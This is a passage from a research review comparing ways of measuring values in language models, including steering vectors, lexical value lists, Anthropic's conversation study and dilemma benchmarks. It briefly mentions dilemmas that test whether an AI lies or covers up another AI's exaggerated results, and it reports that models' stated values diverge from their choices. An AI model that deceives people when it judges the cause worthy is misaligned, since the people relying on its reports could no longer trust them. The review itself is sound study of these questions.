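Adding a direction can make a model's advice more concerned with security, but that direction need not be the reason the model's ordinary advice is cautious. ConVA moved Llama 2 towards all ten values, including those that chat models usually rank low, so a working direction doesn't show that the model prioritises the value. The comparison of methods in Qwen3.5 also shows that very different vectors can have the same effect on the target value, so successful steering doesn't show which of them, if any, the model relies on without steering.

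Intrinsic directions are the best candidates, because they come from a model's own unprompted answers. But answers that express security and answers that don't mostly come from different questions. Questions about locks or savings get answers about security, so the direction may partly represent the topic, a problem similar to the one with the words "digital" and "financial" in Jin and colleagues' first set of texts. A researcher could avoid this by having the model answer each question many times and comparing only answers to the same question.

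The next step would be to take the direction away during ordinary conversations. For a state *a*, this means replacing it with

*a* − (*a*·*v* / |*v*|²) *v*,

which leaves no component along *v*. If the model's advice then became less concerned with security but stayed accurate and fluent, the direction would contribute to its ordinary answers. If the advice hardly changed, the model must have other ways of producing it. Giving the model the PVQ in the same condition would also show whether its ratings and its advice depend on the same internal direction, which comparing the two sets of answers from outside cannot settle.

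## Whether AI systems need a value list of their own

Steering experiments, like the questionnaires, test a model for the values on Schwartz's list. Schwartz derived the list from the requirements of human life, few of which apply to a language model. It has no health to protect, no use for wealth and no family customs to keep. For this reason, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, question whether value systems made for people are suitable for evaluating models. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, add that a model's hedonism score is unlikely to help explain its behavior.

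Schwartz's theory also has no separate scale for some decisions an assistant has to make, such as how openly to admit uncertainty and how far to defer to its developer when a user wants something else. In the SVS, honesty is only one of several benevolence items, and the conformity items about rules come closest to deference.

One argument against a separate list is that models learn from human text and mostly work in roles that people have long held, such as tutor, editor or adviser. A student who asks which job to take needs advice about money, enjoyment and family expectations. Schwartz's values can describe what that advice promotes, even though the model itself doesn't earn a salary. Huang and colleagues themselves found an equivalent for every Schwartz value in Claude's conversations. The objection to using Schwartz's values is therefore much stronger when researchers ask a model whether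 it resembles a pleasure-seeking person than when they use hedonism as a label for its advice.

### Asking models to name their values

Biedma and colleagues tried to build a list from the models' own words. They based their method, ValueLex, on the lexical hypothesis from personality research, the idea that whatever matters to a group of speakers ends up as single words in their language. They ran more than 30 models at various settings, such as temperature, and counted each combination of model and settings as a respondent, for a total of 525. The models answered questions and completed sentences like "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows".

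The team reduced the 43,884 words in the answers to 197 distinct value terms. Factor analysis grouped terms that tended to occur together, a second step grouped them by meaning, and GPT-4 named the groups.

| Dimension | Subdimensions | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-competent, user-oriented | Accuracy, knowledge, helpful, informative |
| Character | Social, idealistic | Friendliness, empathy, altruism, freedom |
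| Integrity | Professional, ethical | Confidentiality, explainability, justice, unbiased |

Base models, by contrast, supplied about a quarter as many words but 564 distinct terms, which formed four groups much like Schwartz's higher-order values. The base model LLaMA listed values such as family, happiness, money, health and faith, while the tuned model Tulu 2 listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. Biedma and colleagues conclude that base models absorb human values from their training text and that tuning shifts them towards a more specialised set. But the shift may be only in how the models describe themselves. A tuned model given a question about "my responses" answers as the assistant and lists what makes a good response.

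Biedma and colleagues also report that the three dimensions do not conflict with one another, whereas achievement and benevolence do in people. Their method could hardly have shown a conflict, because a model listing its good qualities can name both accuracy and kindness without having to choose between them.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for evaluating models, has since adopted the three dimensions as the "unique value system" of language models. The platform reused the list without deriving it again from a new set of models, so this is not a replication.

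### From value words to five factors

Some of the researchers behind generative psychometrics set out to correct ValueLex. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, object that direct questions bring out socially approved answers. By their measure of similarity, ValueLex's words included nothing for achievement, self-direction or hedonism. They therefore collected values from what models write on other subjects:

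1. They gathered model-written texts and value words from four earlier collections, one of them ValueLex, and split the texts into short statements.
2. Kaleido, a language model trained to identify values, named the values behind the statements. Together with ValueLex's words, this gave 1,183 different values.
3. They removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent of two similar terms, and 123 values remained.
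4. A language model wrote one request for advice per value. The team sent all 123 requests to 33 tuned models, each under a default prompt and 20 value-anchoring prompts, which made 693 respondents. ValueLlama scored the answers for every value.
5. Principal component analysis of the scores grouped the values. The team kept five factors and dropped values that did not clearly fit one.

The table shows the five factors. The average correlation between a factor's values is calculated from its published Cronbach's alpha.

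| Factor | Leading values | Number of values | Alpha | Average correlation | Strongest correlation with a Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 43 | 0.96 | 0.34 | Benevolence, 0.65 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 24 | 0.92 | 0.32 | Security, −0.78 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 15 | 0.84 | 0.26 | Security, 0.62 |
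| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 6 | 0.76 | 0.35 | Achievement, 0.66 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 4 | 0.72 | 0.39 | Universalism, 0.47 |

Social responsibility has a high Cronbach's alpha because it contains 43 values, even though they correlate with one another less closely than the four values in rationality do. Four of the five factors have fairly close counterparts in Schwartz's list. Rationality is the most novel factor, and Ye and colleagues take it as a sign that models' values diverge from people's.

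The five factors do little to fill the gaps in Schwartz's list. Honesty falls under social responsibility, along with democracy, teamwork and work–life balance, so a model still gets no separate score for honesty. Deference to a developer is missing unless it counts as rule-following, a factor that also covers punctuality and efficiency.

The larger vocabulary covers more conversations, though Schwartz's ten values also do well for such a short list. In a sample of 512 real conversations chosen from value-laden types, the 123 values applied to all and Schwartz's ten to 93%. But the scorer linked the average conversation to 47.6 of the 123 values, which suggests that it assigns values very readily.

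### The comparison with Schwartz's values

Ye and colleagues compared their factors with Schwartz's values on three tasks. They ran a confirmatory factor analysis, used value scores to predict which of two models is safer, and measured how harmless and helpful a model became after they trained it towards a target profile.

| Measure | Five new factors | Four higher-order values | Ten basic values |
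|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| RMSEA, a measure of misfit (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of safety prediction | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |
| Harmlessness after training | −1.26 | – | −1.40 |
| Helpfulness after training | 2.16 | – | 2.13 |

The new factors do best on every measure except RMSEA, where both versions of Schwartz's system do slightly better. No system comes near the usual 0.90 threshold for the comparative fit index. The test also favours the new factors, because the team had selected the values to suit them and then sorted the same values into Schwartz's categories by similarity in meaning.

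For the safety test, the models answered prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and ValueLlama scored the values in the answers. A classifier then gave each model a safety score *s*, a weighted sum of its value scores, and predicted

*P*(A is safer than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))).

Higher scores for social responsibility, rule-following and rationality predicted greater safety, while higher scores for risk-taking and self-competence predicted less. The prediction is partly circular because, as with FULCRA's provocative questions, a refusal probably raises both the safety score and some of the value scores. Predicting safety from answers to ordinary requests for advice would avoid this problem.

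The number of scores also matters. Schwartz's four higher-order values did better than his ten basic ones despite carrying less detail. This may be because a classifier with ten inputs can fit chance differences between models when there are few of them, and Ye and colleagues list safety scores for only 17. Comparing the five factors with the four higher-order values is therefore fairer. The gap between them is 6 points, and accuracy varied by 9 points for the five factors and 15 for the four values.

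In the training task, the team derived each target profile from people's preferences between pairs of answers. The resulting Schwartz target had the maximum score for hedonism and zero for achievement, which is an odd aim for a helpful assistant. A more sensible target might have closed the gap in the results, which was small and reported without a margin of error.

### What Claude expresses in use

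Huang and colleagues at Anthropic took their list of values from real conversations with Claude. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. To protect privacy, Claude models read these conversations and identified 3,307 values that Claude's answers stated or demonstrated. The team then sorted the values into five groups.

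| Group | Share of all value labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Logic, analysis, sound knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy, self-expression |

Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9%, transparency in 17.4%, clarity in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%. Most other values were rare and depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries", for instance, came up mainly in relationship advice. Transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least from task to task. Since Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, Huang and colleagues suggest that these three may play a similar role for Claude, and that AI systems may need a framework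 of their own.

But the frequent values may reflect the task more than the model. In one of the team's examples, a public conversation, a user asks a chatbot to shorten the titles of products such as plastic chillies. The scorer labels the answer with helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Any competent answer would earn these labels, even a human copywriter's. Huang and colleagues considered leaving out such baseline values but kept them because they make up so much of what the model expresses. They also warn that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own answers. Six reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels in a sample of 80 conversations, but the team did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another.

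### Lists tested by conflict

Counting how often a value appears does not show what a model gives up for it. To test this, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas, for *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* STONIC later reused the set. The paper's 16 value classes come from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Honesty has its own class, truthfulness, alongside others such as privacy, care, freedom, professionalism and creativity.

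Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values behind each of the two actions. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another has exaggerated the results of a drug trial, but exposing the exaggeration would end treatment for dying children. If a model chooses to report the truth, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Chiu and colleagues convert the wins into Elo ratings, as used in chess, to rank the 16 value classes for each model.

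All the leading models of early 2025 put privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They differed on care, which ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rankings also depended on whether the action affected people or other AI systems. On average, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it affected people, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher when it affected other AI systems. Schwartz's questionnaires could not have revealed this difference because they have no items about other AI systems.

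Even with a list made for AI systems, however, the models' stated values did not match their choices. When the team asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values matters more, the rankings correlated at −0.12 and −0.32 with those from the dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. So Schwartz's choice of values cannot be the only reason that a model's questionnaire answers are weakly related to its other behaviour.

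Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict anything outside the dilemmas by comparing 28 models' ratings with published scores on HarmBench, a test of whether models assist with harmful requests. Models with higher ratings for privacy (correlation 0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40) tended to be safer, while those with higher ratings for sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) and care (−0.48) tended to be less safe. Six of the 16 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. This is evidence of a link, but it is weaker than it looks because many of the models are closely related. Schwartz's values might have predicted HarmBench scores equally well, but the team did not score the same choices for them.

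*Stress testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025) uses a far longer list, with 3,302 values from Claude's conversations. Each of its 43,960 questions sets two of these values against each other, and a grader scores how strongly an answer expresses each one. In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a researcher who signs as Tim used these scores to rank the values for each language model. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every value a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict which value an answer will express more strongly, with the same formula as the safety classifier.

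An extra term accounts for questions phrased in favour of one value. In Grok-4, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" −3.41, so the model should choose dramatic craft over narrative restraint in 99.9% of neutrally phrased questions. In GPT-4.1-mini, the strengths are 1.71 and −0.02, so it should do so in 85%.

The rankings predicted the winner on questions left out of the fitting 88.1% of the time for Grok-4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%. In a small test with 20 pairs of values, the rankings also predicted behaviour in longer conversations better than chance. Rewriting borderline harmful requests to appeal to the values a model ranked highest generally did not make it more willing to comply. Tim suspects that training gives models something like hard rules that override other values when they decide whether to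 refuse.

High accuracy doesn't necessarily mean strong values. One question compares "legal justice" with "experience sharing", which an assistant with no personal experiences can hardly express. Values like this will predictably lose such comparisons, whatever the model's priorities. Each of the 3,302 values also appears in only about 27 questions on average.

### Whether the new factors hold up

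If models had a value system of their own, two methods of constructing it should produce similar groups. But ValueLex and the later method by Ye and colleagues often put the same word in different groups.

| Word | ValueLex | Five-factor system |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Character | Social responsibility |
| Accuracy | Competence | Social responsibility |
| Efficiency | Competence | Rule-following |
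| Transparency | Integrity | Social responsibility |
| Justice | Integrity | Social responsibility |

ValueLex and the system of Ye and colleagues both include something like care for others and something like competence, but competence covers different words in each. Risk-taking, the second factor in Ye and colleagues' system, has no equivalent in ValueLex.

The prompts could explain the risk-taking factor, which sets adventure against safety. Of the 693 respondents, 660 were models told to hold one of Schwartz's values. Such roles are enough to produce Schwartz's circle, so they could also produce this factor, even if the models themselves do not differ on it. Risk-taking correlates at 0.59 with openness to change and −0.69 with conservation, so it may largely be Schwartz's axis between those two, carried over from the prompts. Ye and colleagues reply that telling a model to favour power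 does not determine how self-direction relates to other values. That is true of a single role, but the relations between the other values then show how models imagine people.

Neither team reports whether the factors recur in each model family. Ye and colleagues found that a model's value scores were similar on two sets of prompts, with an average correlation of 0.87 across 17 models. This does not show that values group into the same factors in Qwen as in GPT. The half of the data they held back for the factor analysis can contain the same models under other prompts. A stronger test would build the factors from some companies' models and check them on the others'. Tim found that Claude's and Grok's value rankings are negatively correlated, so at least the priorities vary widely between companies.

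To learn whether a new factor predicts behaviour that Schwartz's values miss, a researcher can add it to them and calculate

gain = *R*²(ten values and the new factor) − *R*²(ten values),

where *R*² is the share of the differences in behaviour that the scores explain in models not used for fitting. Rationality is the most promising candidate, because it overlaps least with Schwartz's list. It might predict, for example, whether a model corrects a user's false belief. The comparisons by Ye and colleagues replace one system with the other, so they leave the gain from any single factor unknown.

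### The missing human baseline

Tens of thousands of people have answered Schwartz's questionnaires, so researchers could tell that a model's low score for power is mostly typical of humans. There is no comparable human data for the finding that Claude expressed helpfulness in 23.4% of conversations. Huang and colleagues also extracted values from the users' messages, where authenticity was the most frequent at 3.8%. These figures cannot serve as a baseline because the users were asking for help rather than giving it, and the team counted only values that users stated explicitly.

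Researchers need to compare an AI system with people in the same role to tell whether its values are particular to AI or shared by anyone who answers questions for a living. Human tutors, editors and support staff might also score high on clarity and thoroughness. The Q-sort study shows that a new set of value statements can be given to people from the start. The 123 requests for advice would suit this comparison well, since people could answer them in writing and the same scorer could read both sets of answers.

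Even deference to a developer has human parallels. Nurses sometimes receive instructions they think are wrong, and employees must decide when to follow a company policy that a customer objects to. Items about such situations could measure what Schwartz's questionnaires leave out and still allow comparison with people.
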